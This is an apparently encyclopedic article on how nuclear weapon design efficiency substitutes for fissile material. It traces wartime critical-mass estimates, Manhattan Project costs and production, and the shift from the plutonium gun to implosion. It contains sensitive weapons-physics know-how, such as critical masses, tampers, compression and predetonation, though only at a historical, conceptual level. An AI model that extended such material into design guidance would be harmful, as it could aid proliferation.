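# Nuclear weapon design efficiency as a substitute for fissile material

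## Fissile material, critical mass and ways to measure design efficiency

The design efficiency of a nuclear weapon measures how much its design gets out of its fissile material, which can sustain a fast chain reaction of splitting atoms. In weapons, this material is either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to make. A state that wants more weapons can build more plants to make the material or look for designs that need less of it per weapon.

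*Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), a guide from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, calls the lack of fissile material the main constraint on building nuclear weapons. The constraint was severe from May to July 1945, when the reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, supplied only five to seven kilograms of plutonium a month, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories* (2025). These figures are approximate because he read them off a barely legible microfilm graph. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, puts the world's stocks at the start of 2025 at about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium.

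### Fission and the two materials

Fission is the splitting of an atom's nucleus. When a neutron, one of the particles that make up the nucleus, strikes certain heavy atoms, the nucleus can split into two lighter ones, releasing energy and more neutrons, which can go on to split other nuclei. If each fission causes on average exactly one more, the reaction holds steady, as in a power station. If it causes more than one, the reaction grows, and in a bomb it grows extremely fast. *Basic Nuclear Physics and Weapons Effects*, a chapter in a US Department of Defense handbook, puts the energy from fission at millions of times that of the chemical reactions in ordinary explosives.

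Few kinds of atom can fuel a nuclear weapon. Natural uranium is mostly a mixture of two isotopes, forms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. Only about 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which absorbs too many neutrons without splitting. The physicist Henry Smyth wrote in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's official 1945 account, that no block of natural uranium metal, however large, can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, and in highly enriched uranium that share is far above the natural level.

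The two isotopes behave identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to sort them by their slight difference in weight. In 1940 one laboratory method used a magnet to bend the paths of charged uranium atoms, and the paths of the lighter atoms bent more. A single instrument would have needed 27,000 years to separate one gram of uranium-235, according to a Department of Energy history of the Manhattan Project (2010). Another method pushed uranium gas through a porous barrier, which the lighter molecules cross a little more readily. Each pass separated the isotopes so slightly that a plant had to repeat the step a vast number of times.

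Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. It forms inside a nuclear reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and chemists then extract it from the used fuel. This step is easier than enrichment because plutonium and uranium are different elements and can be separated chemically. But the used fuel is so radioactive that workers must handle it by remote control behind heavy shielding. The National Park Service's *Producing Plutonium* gives a ratio of about 4,000 pounds of uranium to each pound of plutonium. The engineers who planned the first large plants had very little data to work from. Their only working reactor ran at 0.2 kilowatts, and Smyth recounts that the chemists had studied plutonium in samples totaling half a milligram.

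Fissile material was therefore the dominant cost. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first bombs, spent about $1.89 billion to the end of 1945. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists $1,188 million for Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium, $390 million for Hanford, and $74 million for Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, estimates that about 80% of the money went on plants for making fissile material and 4% on Los Alamos.

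Nearly three quarters of the total paid for construction and, most likely, other one-off costs, and the plants kept producing after the war. Brookings divides the total by the handful of bombs ready in 1945 to get $5 billion each in 1996 prices, but this average is a poor guide to what one more bomb would have cost. The Los Alamos figure also leaves out some of the scientific work, since research elsewhere took another $70 million. Even so, the proportions explain the appeal of better designs. Halving the material in each weapon would allow as many extra weapons as building a second Oak Ridge and a second Hanford, and the whole design laboratory had cost about a twentieth as much as the original two sites. Design research is less predictable, though, than building a plant of known type, which will produce roughly what its builders expect.

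### Why a critical mass exists

Fission releases neutrons throughout a lump of fissile material, and some escape through its surface. In a small lump, most escape before they hit a nucleus, and the reaction dies out. A ball twice as wide has four times the surface but eight times the volume, so it loses a smaller share of its neutrons. The physics text *Nuclear Explosions* treats this as a case of the square-cube law.

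The critical mass is the smallest amount of a fissile material that sustains a chain reaction under stated conditions. At that size, neutron gains balance losses. The Department of Defense lists seven factors that determine whether a piece of material is critical: its isotope, amount, shape, density, enrichment, purity and surroundings. A designer or plant manager has some control over each of them. Plutonium and uranium therefore have no single critical mass, and a figure given without its conditions can badly mislead anyone estimating how many bombs a plant will supply.

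A reflector is a layer around the fissile material that returns some of the neutrons that would otherwise escape, so a smaller mass is enough to be critical.

The critical mass of fissile material falls as its density rises, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Do Nuclear Weapons Work?* (2016) explains. Compression brings the nuclei closer together, so a neutron is more likely to meet one before it reaches the surface. An amount too small to sustain a reaction can therefore become more than enough without any material being added. The implosion bomb, the type that the United States dropped on Nagasaki, uses an explosion to compress its core, the part that holds the fissile material. The gun-type bomb, used at Hiroshima, fires one piece of fissile material at another and does not reduce the critical mass through compression.

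### Why most of the material does not fission

After the material reaches a critical mass, the growing chain reaction heats it and drives it outward. As the nuclei move apart, more neutrons escape, and the reaction stops with much of the fuel unused. Smyth described the outcome as a race between how fast neutrons cause new fissions and how fast the bomb flies apart. The whole process lasts about a millionth of a second, and he blamed almost all the project's technical difficulties on how short that time was.

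Designers can help the reaction by improving its starting conditions or by holding the bomb together slightly longer. A heavy reflector does some of both, and is called a tamper because its inertia slows the expansion. According to Smyth, a tamper reduces the critical mass more than it improves efficiency, because reflected neutrons take time to return and the bomb may have flown apart before they have any effect. The same design change can therefore greatly reduce the critical mass while adding much less to the energy released per kilogram.

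A stray neutron can also start the chain reaction while the parts of the bomb are still coming together. The early release of energy then pushes the parts away from each other, and the explosion may be so weak that it is nearly useless. Slower assembly leaves more time for this to happen, so whether a material will work in a bomb depends partly on how quickly the design can bring it together.

### What knowledge can change

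Better knowledge can raise the number of bombs a planner expects from a plant in three quite different ways that look the same in a forecast.

Better measurements can correct an estimate of how much material a bomb needs without making any bomb more efficient. If physicists believe a bomb needs 20 kilograms and then find that it needs 10, the number of bombs they expect from a given stock doubles, but the design hasn't improved. Such corrections can still matter a great deal, because governments rely on these estimates to decide whether to build a plant and how large to make it. According to Smyth, the margins of error on critical size were still wide when Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that more than a year later, with the Hanford reactors partly built, nobody was sure how much plutonium a weapon would need.

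Knowledge can also make an unusable material usable. In July 1944 Los Alamos gave up on a gun-type plutonium bomb because assembly would have been too slow to keep the chain reaction from starting early. The military value of Hanford's plutonium then depended on whether implosion could be made to work. This kind of gain can't be expressed as a percentage, because the old design would have produced no usable weapons and the calculation would require dividing by zero.

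The third kind of gain is efficiency in the ordinary sense, getting more from each kilogram of a material that already works. Postwar designers pursued it with composite cores, which use both plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and with levitated cores, which have a gap between them and the surrounding material. This gain comes closest to substituting design for material, and a fair measurement must exclude the other two kinds.

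### Three measures and the design multiplier

Weapons per kilogram is the number of weapons that a stock of fissile material supplies, divided by the mass of the stock. Yield per kilogram is the explosive energy released per kilogram of material, usually expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same energy. The fission fraction is the share of the fissile material that fissions before the bomb blows itself apart. The Department of Energy's *Yield/Efficiency* defines the efficiency of an atomic bomb as its actual yield divided by its theoretical maximum yield, and for a fission-only weapon this is equivalent to the fission fraction.

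Weapons per kilogram is the easiest of these measures to apply to historical records. Wellerstein converts wartime stocks into "weapon equivalents" by dividing them by the contents of the two 1945 bombs, 64 kilograms of enriched uranium for Hiroshima and 6.2 kilograms of plutonium for Nagasaki. By the end of 1945 Oak Ridge had shipped about 257 kilograms of enriched uranium, enough for four Hiroshima-type bombs. Hanford had made only about 102 kilograms of plutonium, but that was enough for 16 Nagasaki-type bombs. These are cumulative production totals, and the July 1945 test in New Mexico and the two attacks on Japan had already used some of the material. The totals still show that the mass of fissile material alone is a poor guide to the size of an arsenal.

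The tenfold difference in weapons per kilogram reflects different materials as well as different methods, so it does not measure the gain from design alone. The same problem arises with any core that combines uranium and plutonium. By the spring of 1946 Oak Ridge was producing around 70 kilograms of enriched uranium a month, several times Hanford's output of plutonium. A design that replaced some of the plutonium with uranium would raise the number of weapons per kilogram of plutonium even if it used the two materials together no more efficiently. That was an advantage to a government short of plutonium, though part of it came from substituting a plentiful material for a scarce one. Any figure for weapons per kilogram is therefore ambiguous unless the material is specified.

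The design multiplier is the number of weapons, or the total yield, that a new design gets from a stock of material, divided by what the old design got from it. A hypothetical example shows why the choice between weapons and yield matters. A country has 100 kilograms of material. Its old design uses 10 kilograms per weapon, of which one kilogram fissions, and its new design uses 5 kilograms per weapon.

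| Design | Weapons from 100 kg | Total yield (old weapon = 1) | Fission fraction | Multiplier by weapons | Multiplier by yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, 10 kg each | 10 | 10 | 10% | – | – |
| New, 5 kg each, same yield | 20 | 20 | 20% | 2 | 2 |
| New, 5 kg each, three quarters of the yield | 20 | 15 | 15% | 2 | 1.5 |
| New, 5 kg each, half the yield | 20 | 10 | 10% | 2 | 1 |

The country doubles its number of weapons in all three cases. It doubles its total yield only if each new weapon has the same yield as the old one, which requires doubling the fission fraction. In the bottom row, the country divides the same total yield among twice as many weapons. Even this takes some skill, because Smyth noted that larger bombs release more energy per kilogram, so a smaller one will tend to release less unless something else in the design improves.

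How much weight each multiplier deserves depends on the weapons' purpose. The Department of Defense holds that any one nuclear weapon, used effectively, should defeat any one military target, which favours counting weapons. Smyth also saw good reason to think that larger explosions cause less destruction per unit of energy, so twenty bombs of half the yield might do more damage than ten of the full yield. He concluded that the best size for a bomb was not easy to determine, and a multiplier can't determine it either.

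The multiplier applies to a country's whole stock only if the country melts down its old cores and makes new ones; otherwise, it applies only to material added after the design change. Growth in material and improvement in design also multiply each other's effects. If the stock of material doubles while the material per weapon halves, a force of ten weapons grows to forty, whereas either change alone would add only ten.

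### The ceiling

Yield per kilogram has an upper limit because a fission weapon cannot fission more than all of its material. A weapon that fissions a tenth of its material can improve at most tenfold, and one that fissions half can at most double its yield per kilogram. Large early gains therefore leave less room for later ones. Expanding production has no comparable limit, since a government with enough uranium and money can always build another plant.

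The number of weapons has a different limit. Designers can keep making smaller weapons after the fission fraction stops rising, but each weapon still needs enough material to sustain a chain reaction under the best conditions they can create.

Fusion, the joining of light nuclei such as those of hydrogen, can raise a weapon's yield per kilogram of fissile material. A small amount of fusion fuel inside a fission bomb releases extra neutrons, which split more of the fissile material. A hydrogen bomb also gets part of its energy from the fusion fuel itself, so its yield per kilogram of fissile material can exceed what complete fission of that material would give, although the fission fraction still cannot exceed 100%.

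## How estimates of critical mass changed, 1939–1943

Governments had to know roughly how much fissile material a bomb needed before anyone could design one that used less, and for most of the war they did not know. Between March 1940 and the spring of 1943, the estimated critical mass of uranium-235 rose a hundredfold, from 0.6 kilograms to about 60. The modern value for a bare sphere (one with no reflector around it) is 46 kilograms. The physical requirement never changed, but the revised estimates changed what people decided to build and how soon.

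### From tonnes to a pound

Physicists first estimated the critical mass of natural uranium. In 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin put it in tonnes, far too much for a practical weapon. In fact, natural uranium metal can't sustain a chain reaction in any quantity. Rudolf Peierls, a German-born theorist at the University of Birmingham, tried to correct a mistake of Perrin's, according to *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020). He published his own theory of critical mass in the autumn of 1939 but included no numbers because, as Reed explains in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (2025), physicists knew the necessary data only roughly.

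Around February 1940 Otto Frisch, an Austrian refugee who had helped to explain fission a year earlier, asked Peierls what would happen in a large piece of pure uranium-235. They put rough values into Peierls's theory and got a critical mass of about 600 grams. The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* told the British government that a bomb with a critical size of "about one pound" could equal 1,000 tons of dynamite. Frisch and Peierls expected that separating enough uranium-235 would take several months at best and that the cost was "certainly not prohibitive". Because Germany might already be working on the same idea, they wanted production to start at once, if only as a counter-threat.

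Frisch and Peierls's estimate of the critical mass was about 75 times too low, mainly because they set the probability of a fast neutron splitting a uranium-235 nucleus when the two meet about eight times too high. The Los Alamos physicist Mark Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, suspects that a Paris measurement misled them. The measurement covered every kind of collision between fast neutrons and natural uranium, most of which do not cause fission. If fission is more likely, a neutron travels a shorter distance before it splits a nucleus, so a smaller ball of uranium can hold in enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. The mass of a ball grows with the cube of its width, so a moderate error in that distance becomes a very large error in the mass.

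Frisch and Peierls called the critical size the only uncertainty in their argument and warned that a much larger value would make the technical difficulties worse. They proposed separating a small amount of uranium-235 immediately to resolve this uncertainty.

The memorandum reached Henry Tizard, head of the government's committee on the science of air warfare, who asked the physicist George Thomson to convene a group to examine it. This became the MAUD committee, named after a misread reference to a housekeeper in a telegram. Britain classed Frisch and Peierls as enemy aliens, so they could advise the committee but not sit on it.

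The error probably helped them to get that hearing. A pound of material and a few months' work sounded manageable for Britain during a war, and 46 kilograms would have sounded much less so. But no official is on record as saying he would have rejected a larger figure, and the committee did not lose interest when its own estimates rose. Much more important, Frisch and Peierls correctly saw that using pure uranium-235 instead of natural uranium reduced the requirement from tonnes to something an aircraft could carry, which would have been true with the right number too. In *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), an analysis of the physics, Reed judges their reasoning "fundamentally sound" despite the figure.

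### The MAUD committee sizes a plant

James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron and a member of the committee, quickly saw that the 600 grams must be wrong. In 1939 the American physicist Merle Tuve had published a measurement that implied a chance of fission about a twenty-fifth of what Frisch and Peierls had assumed. Chadwick correctly guessed that the true value lay between the two. He started a programme of measurements at Liverpool's cyclotron, a particle accelerator, and Frisch joined it. By then Frisch had already made a measurement at Birmingham that came out at less than a quarter of his earlier guess.

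These experiments had to use natural uranium because nobody had enough of the separated isotope, and the Liverpool results were accurate only to within about a factor of two. Even so, they changed the estimate greatly. By the summer of 1941 the committee put the most likely critical mass at 9 kilograms and gave a pessimistic figure of 43 kilograms, which was almost exactly right.

In its final report, the MAUD Committee (1941) based an industrial plan on the likely value. Its members wrote that they had begun "with more skepticism than belief" but now thought that a bomb with some 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of uranium-235 would do as much damage as 1,800 tons of TNT. A plant costing about £5 million could make a kilogram a day, enough for three bombs a month. Imperial Chemical Industries, the British chemical company, estimated that enough uranium-235 for one bomb could exist by late 1943.

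Those numbers depended heavily on the critical mass. At the pessimistic value, each bomb would have needed about 54 kilograms, assuming the material rises in proportion, and the same plant would have supplied one every eight weeks. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima held 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, nearly six times what the committee had planned for. The members admitted that they were still unsure of the critical size. They also said nobody could test the principle on a small scale, because even the smallest possible bomb would take a great deal of time and money. They thought it "most unlikely" that the error was large enough to change their conclusions, and they recommended giving the work the highest priority.

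They were probably right about the decision itself. Their case rested on how destructive the weapon would be and on the danger of being without one. Both arguments would still have held if the plant had needed to be five times as large, but the schedule would have been unworkable.

### The United States commits without a firm figure

The MAUD reports reached Washington in July 1941 and strongly influenced American views of whether a bomb was feasible, according to *The atomic bomb* (2026). In October two American scientists visited Britain, where James Chadwick told them there was a 99% chance of producing an explosion if they had pure uranium-235.

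In a report to the president of the National Academy of Sciences dated 6 November 1941, a committee under the physicist Arthur Compton estimated that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of fissile material. The range was wide chiefly because of the same uncertain probability that had misled Frisch and Peierls. The committee added that it would be hard to narrow the range until considerable quantities of separated or enriched uranium were available. Planners therefore needed a good estimate to decide how large a plant to build, but could not get one without the plant's product.

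Compton's committee avoided the circularity by deciding that the size of the bomb was "not one of major importance", because a larger bomb would also destroy more. It started from the total destruction it wanted and estimated that devastating Germany's military and industrial targets would take 1 to 10 tons of uranium-235. One ton would make some 500 bombs at the lower limit of the critical mass estimate or about ten at the upper limit, but on this reasoning the damage would be much the same. The committee was in effect measuring the yield from a stock of material rather than the number of weapons.

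That way of planning is reasonable for a country with tonnes of material, but it doesn't work for the first bomb, which cannot exist until the plant has produced at least one critical mass. The committee expected a separation plant to cost $50 million to $100 million, and Oak Ridge eventually cost almost twelve times the upper figure. However, the critical mass was only one of many things the early planners had to guess.

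The committee recommended first spending only part of the sum, some millions of dollars, on trial separation units, uranium-235 samples for measurement, and preliminary engineering, so that plans would be ready when the requirements were better known.

The American project expanded before critical mass had been measured well. In December 1941 Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, announced an "all out" effort. At Compton's request, the physicists Gregory Breit and Robert Oppenheimer reexamined the critical mass in February 1942 and estimated it at 5 kilograms, lower than MAUD's likely value and about a ninth of the true value of 46 kilograms. By May the cost of taking every promising production method to full scale had reached $500 million. Smyth's postwar paraphrase of the report that President Roosevelt approved on 17 June 1942 gives the requirement as "a number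 of kilograms", which could mean either 5 or 46.

In May, James Conant, the president of Harvard and Bush's close colleague, had explained why such vagueness might be tolerable. According to Smyth, he argued that if atomic bombs would decide the war, there was virtually no limit to the effort they deserved. An official who believed that could approve the project without knowing whether each bomb needed a few kilograms of fissile material or dozens.

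The uncertainty was a much bigger problem for General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who took charge of the project in September 1942 and had to build the plants. In October, he asked scientists in Chicago how accurate their estimate was. He wrote in his memoirs, in a passage reproduced by the Nuclear Museum, that the answer "completely destroyed any thought of reasonable planning" for the plants. He compared himself to a caterer told to prepare for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

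### Heisenberg's figures

Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist of Germany's uranium project, gave figures for the critical mass that ranged from a few kilograms to two tons. Historians have long argued over whether a mistaken estimate stopped Germany from trying to build a bomb. The physicist Klaus Gottstein collects the evidence in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (2016). Gottstein worked for two decades at the institute Heisenberg directed, and he writes partly to defend Heisenberg.

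An anonymous report to German Army Ordnance in the spring of 1942, which historians presume reflects Heisenberg's view, estimated the critical mass at 10 to 100 kilograms. In June of that year, a field marshal asked Heisenberg how large a bomb must be to destroy a city like London, and he reportedly said about the size of a pineapple. The inventor Manfred von Ardenne recalled in his memoirs that Heisenberg had spoken of only a few kilograms around 1942.

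On 6 August 1945 Heisenberg heard the news of Hiroshima at Farm Hall, an English country house where the British were holding ten German scientists and secretly recording their conversations. He did not believe the bomb was atomic, because he could not imagine that the Americans had obtained two tons of uranium-235. The chemist Otto Hahn objected that Heisenberg used to tell him a bomb needed 50 kilograms. By 14 August Heisenberg was lecturing his fellow prisoners on a correct theory of the bomb.

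If Heisenberg had believed all along that the critical mass was two tons, the mistake would explain his wartime advice that a bomb was beyond Germany's means. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, took the remark as a sign that Heisenberg had never worked seriously on a weapon, and thought perhaps he had not wanted to know the answer. Carl Meyer and Günter Schwarz went through Heisenberg's calculations of 1939 and 1940 and found that they stopped one step short of a figure for the critical mass. They suggest that Heisenberg was bluffing about the two tons because he still thought he was ahead of the Americans and did not want to reveal what he knew in front of a British officer. Gottstein prefers a simpler explanation, that after three years of other work Heisenberg had forgotten a figure he had only ever estimated roughly.

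Hahn's objection is the best evidence that the smaller figures were real. He made it spontaneously, not knowing he was being recorded, whereas the pineapple comparison and von Ardenne's few kilograms come from later recollection or report. If the smaller figures were current in 1942, then a belief that a bomb needed two tons cannot explain why Germany gave up on building one that year.

The Army Ordnance range is stronger evidence for the same point, because it lies entirely within the range Compton's committee had relied on when it urged the United States to go ahead. The two governments reached opposite decisions from similar estimates because they had different views of what their factories could do. According to Gottstein, the Germans concluded that producing even kilograms of uranium-235 would take many years and more industry than a country at war could spare, and probably more than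 its enemies could spare either.

The lack of a settled figure for critical mass may still have mattered in a smaller way, because without one nobody in Germany could work out the size and cost of a plant, as the MAUD committee had done. But a government that wanted the bomb would have asked for that figure, and Heisenberg could evidently have produced one. The vague estimates therefore look more like a result of the project's low priority than a cause of it.

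### Los Alamos revises the figure

When Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943, Oppenheimer, now its director, gave the bare critical mass of uranium-235 as about 60 kilograms. Some changes in the estimates came from theory alone; a cruder method gave 200 kilograms from the same data. Mark Chadwick put Oppenheimer's listed data into the formula Los Alamos was using and got 77 kilograms, so Oppenheimer may have made an arithmetic error. In March Richard Tolman, a physicist who advised Groves, had written down 30 kilograms, give or take 15.

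In July Oppenheimer warned that a bomb would need three times as much material as previously estimated. According to Atomic Archive, this meant that the electromagnetic plant under construction at Oak Ridge might not produce enough uranium-235 in time, even if it worked well. Ernest Lawrence, whose Berkeley laboratory had developed the process, immediately lobbied Groves to change the equipment to increase its output.

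In the autumn Enrico Fermi, who had built the first reactor, lowered his estimate of the number of neutrons released per fission by about a tenth. Oppenheimer told Groves that this change meant 40% more material would be needed. Los Alamos adopted the new value immediately because of Fermi's reputation, and in October Bethe calculated a critical mass of 83 kilograms. Later measurements showed that Fermi's original value had already been too low.

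The last column of the table shows how much these revisions could change a forecast. It divides a fixed stock of material, the 257 kilograms that Oak Ridge had shipped by the end of 1945, by each estimate.

| Date | Estimate by | Critical mass of uranium-235 (kg) | Critical masses in 257 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | 0.6 | about 430 |
| Summer 1941 | MAUD committee, most likely | 9 | 29 |
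| Summer 1941 | MAUD committee, pessimistic | 43 | 6 |
| November 1941 | Compton's committee | 2–100 | 3–130 |
| February 1942 | Breit and Oppenheimer | 5 | 51 |
| March 1943 | Tolman | 30 | 9 |
| April 1943 | Oppenheimer | 60 | 4 |
| October 1943 | Bethe | 83 | 3 |
| – | Modern value | 46 | 6 |

The last column gives numbers of critical masses, which differ from numbers of bombs because Oak Ridge's product was not pure uranium-235 and a real bomb is not a bare sphere. But a planner who expected 51 critical masses in February 1942 and three in October 1943 would have seen the expected arsenal from the same amount of uranium shrink by more than nine tenths. Mark Chadwick describes the Los Alamos scientists swinging between depression and elation as their estimates of the material needed rose and fell.

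### Better data and the first direct tests

Los Alamos could not expect enough uranium-235 or plutonium for a direct test for a year or two, so its scientists set out to measure the quantities needed to calculate critical mass. They had four accelerators taken apart at American universities and moved to New Mexico, where all four were running by July 1943. The samples were tiny, and one early comparison of the two materials used 17 millionths of a gram of plutonium. In mid-1944 Robert Wilson, who had just taken over the laboratory's research physics division, still called some of the results "a disgrace".

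Mark Chadwick traced this work through the laboratory's archives and compared the wartime measurements with modern ones. The uncertainty in the chance of fission often exceeded 25–50% in 1943 but fell to 5–10% by 1945. The uncertainty in the number of neutrons per fission fell from an initial 15% or more to a few percent.

With the much better data of spring 1945, the same kind of calculation gave 66 kilograms, slightly further from the true value than Oppenheimer's 60. The earlier figure was close by luck, because two errors largely cancelled out. In 1943 the physicists overestimated the chance of fission, which made the critical mass look too small, and underestimated the number of neutrons it releases, which made it look too large. The 1945 figure was 20 kilograms too high. Nearly half of that error came from the simplified formula, which gives 55 kilograms even with modern data, and the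 rest came from errors that remained in the data.

The measurements gave reason to trust the estimate. Mark Chadwick estimated that the data of early 1943 were consistent with a critical mass of 27 to 270 kilograms, and that the 1945 data narrowed the range to 52 to 80 kilograms. He worked out these ranges decades later because the wartime scientists seldom recorded margins of error. Tolman's "give or take 15" is the only margin on a critical mass that Chadwick found in the documents he cites.

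Even the narrower range left out the true value, and only experiments on real material could correct the error. Los Alamos began receiving spheres of enriched uranium in October 1944, plutonium spheres in February or March 1945, and larger uranium spheres only in April 1945. Measurements on the uranium gave a bare critical mass of about 51 kilograms, within 10 percent of the modern value. By then most of the design work on both bombs was done, based on calculations. Groves recalled that the uncertainty about how much material a bomb needed had "plagued us continuously" until shortly before the test of July 1945.

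## Implosion and the first two bombs, 1943–1945

In 1943, Los Alamos planned two gun-type bombs, one using uranium-235 and the other plutonium, while its physicists were still working out how much material a bomb would need. The plutonium gun, code-named Thin Man, got most of the effort because it looked like the surest route to a weapon and the laboratory expected to adapt it easily for uranium. Implosion was a fallback in case the gun ran into unexpected trouble, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Tale of Two Bomb Designs* (2023).

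William Parsons, the naval officer who ran the ordnance work, favoured the familiar gun method and gave implosion a low priority. The physicist Seth Neddermeyer carried out the first implosion trials in relative obscurity, according to the Department of Energy. The mathematician John von Neumann visited in the autumn of 1943 and argued that a better implosion could produce an efficient explosion from less fissile material. Bombs could then be ready sooner, and their plutonium would not have to be extremely pure. Oppenheimer was excited and gave George Kistiakowsky, a chemist and explosives expert, the job of perfecting the method. The prospect of saving material won implosion more attention and better staff, but the laboratory still gave priority to the gun, a simpler method that it expected to work.

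Los Alamos also studied saving material by replacing uranium metal with uranium hydride, a compound of uranium and hydrogen that was expected to have a smaller critical mass. The physicist Edward Teller championed the idea, but the laboratory's theorists concluded that a hydride bomb would release too little energy to be worthwhile. Bethe later recalled its efficiency as "negligible or less", and Los Alamos had dropped the idea by August 1944. Teller returned to it after the war, and in 1953 a new Californian laboratory that he had helped to found tested two hydride devices. Each released the energy of only about 200 tons of TNT, less than half the lowest forecast, and the first left the bottom third of its 300-foot tower standing.

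### The plutonium gun fails

In the spring of 1944, Los Alamos made the discovery that ruled out the plutonium gun. Plutonium from a reactor underwent spontaneous fission, in which a nucleus splits without a neutron to set it off, far more often than the tiny accelerator-made samples on which the laboratory had based its plans. *Introduction* (Hoddeson and Westfall, 2010) describes the three graduate students who took the measurements in a Forest Service log cabin 14 miles from the main laboratory, where they had worked every day for eight months.

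Plutonium that stays in a reactor long enough can absorb another neutron and become plutonium-240, an isotope that often splits spontaneously. Each split releases neutrons, which can start the chain reaction too early in a gun-type bomb. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned that this might happen.

Purifying the plutonium further would not have helped, because chemists cannot separate one isotope of plutonium from another, and separating them by weight would have been even harder than enriching uranium. In 1942 a committee that included Oppenheimer and Lawrence had considered a British warning about impurities in plutonium and concluded that higher purity would solve any problem. A faster gun would have been too long for any existing or planned bomber. On 17 July 1944 the project's leaders agreed to stop work on Thin Man.

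By then, according to Atomic Archive, the first Hanford reactor and the first plant for extracting plutonium were almost complete, a second reactor was half built, and work on the third had not begun. Los Alamos National Laboratory says Groves did not want to lose the time and money already spent on plutonium. He had a much better reason to continue, because the uranium gun could deliver little on its own.

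On 7 August he gave General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, a new timetable. One uranium gun bomb would be ready by 1 August 1945, and one or two more by the end of that year. If the experiments went well, small implosion weapons using either uranium or plutonium would be ready in the second quarter of 1945. The military expected to need more than one bomb to help end the war. Without implosion, a project that cost nearly $2 billion would have produced two or three in 1945.

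Implosion therefore mattered first because it was the only way to use Hanford's plutonium in a bomb. The last item on von Neumann's list, that the plutonium need not be extremely pure, proved decisive, because a method fast enough to tolerate stray neutrons from impurities could also tolerate those from plutonium-240. Saving material, the more exciting promise in 1943, was secondary until the method worked.

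### The reorganisation of Los Alamos

Oppenheimer wrote to Groves on 18 July that implosion now had to take priority over everything else. He then reorganized the laboratory around it, in July according to the Department of Energy and in August according to other accounts. The physicist Robert Bacher led a new G Division (for "gadget") to experiment with implosion and design the bomb. Kistiakowsky led X Division, which handled the explosives. Bethe continued to lead the theoretical work, and Parsons concentrated on building complete bombs and delivering them.

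A single group took over work on the gun. Enriched uranium has far less spontaneous fission than reactor plutonium, so the gun could be slower, shorter and simpler. Groves still treated it as insurance, and in December 1944 he ordered Oppenheimer to put it ahead of implosion so that it would be ready by 1 July 1945. By early May the bomb was complete except for its uranium, which Oak Ridge had yet to supply. More design work could have brought the Hiroshima bomb forward only by reducing the amount of uranium it required.

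Making plutonium usable took a great deal of skilled labour. Oppenheimer had originally thought that Los Alamos would need 50 scientists and 50 technicians. By April 1945 it employed about 6,100 people, according to Groves's memorandum *Atomic Fission Bombs* (1945), nearly as many as the 6,500 running Hanford. Oak Ridge had about 47,000 operators and 32,000 construction workers. Many of the people at Los Alamos were not scientists, and some would have been there even if the plutonium gun had worked. But implosion was a cheap way to make the plutonium usable, since even charging it with the laboratory's entire wartime cost would add only about a fifth to what the project had spent on Hanford.

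Spending in dollars understates what implosion required, because the project could not simply hire more physicists of Bethe's quality. Implosion took them away from other work, and Oppenheimer and Bethe gave the hydrogen bomb a low priority. Teller, who wanted to work on little besides the hydrogen bomb, gave up the implosion theory group in June 1944 and was succeeded by Rudolf Peierls, co-author of the British memorandum of 1940. The work also put the staff's health at risk. By the end of the war, half the experienced chemists and metallurgists had to stop working with plutonium because too much of it had turned up in their urine.

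### A worse forecast in April 1945

Work on implosion did not steadily reduce the material needed per bomb. On 23 April 1945 Groves told Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, that "scientific difficulties" had ended hopes of an implosion bomb in the late spring. As a result, he wrote, the bomb would "require more material" and give "less explosive effect per pound of weight". The laboratory had switched to a more conservative design that was more likely to work but was expected to be less efficient. Groves may have meant the weight of the whole bomb rather than of the plutonium, but the forecast had worsened in either case.

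He expected 4,000 to 6,000 tons of TNT from an implosion bomb and 8,000 to 20,000 from a gun bomb, which he called "more certain, more powerful". He based his plan of operations on the gun bomb. The first would be ready around 1 August and the second before the end of the year, with others about every sixty days after that. If progress continued, implosion bombs would be ready every ten days from late August.

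Even this disappointing implosion bomb was worth having. In sixty days the military would get six of them, with a combined yield of 24,000 to 36,000 tons, compared with one gun bomb of at most 20,000 tons. This comparison depends on the expected output of the two plants as well as on the designs. Still, a weapon with a lower yield could be the better use of the project's total resources, because Hanford's plutonium could not be used in the gun bomb.

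Hanford could hardly have supplied enough plutonium for a bomb much earlier, although Groves blamed the delay on science. By Wellerstein's approximate figures, Los Alamos had received only about 0.7 kilograms of plutonium when Groves wrote, and the total did not pass 6.2 kilograms, the amount in the Nagasaki bomb, until the end of May. A more efficient design might have gained a few weeks, but in April there was almost no plutonium for the core of even a perfect one.

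The promised rate of a bomb every ten days was also optimistic given the supply of fissile material. Three bombs a month would have required nearly 19 kilograms of plutonium, and Hanford's monthly output first reached that level in October. In August it produced about 12.6 kilograms, enough for two bombs. Oak Ridge was then shipping roughly 19 kilograms of enriched uranium a month, less than a third of the amount used in the Hiroshima bomb.

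### The Trinity test

Fissile material was scarce when planning for the first nuclear test, code-named Trinity, began in March 1944. One of the planners' main concerns was how to recover the material if no nuclear explosion took place, according to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*, a history by the laboratory. The project had a steel container weighing over 200 tons made for this purpose and hauled it into the New Mexico desert. The bomb was eventually exploded outside the container, which stood half a mile away.

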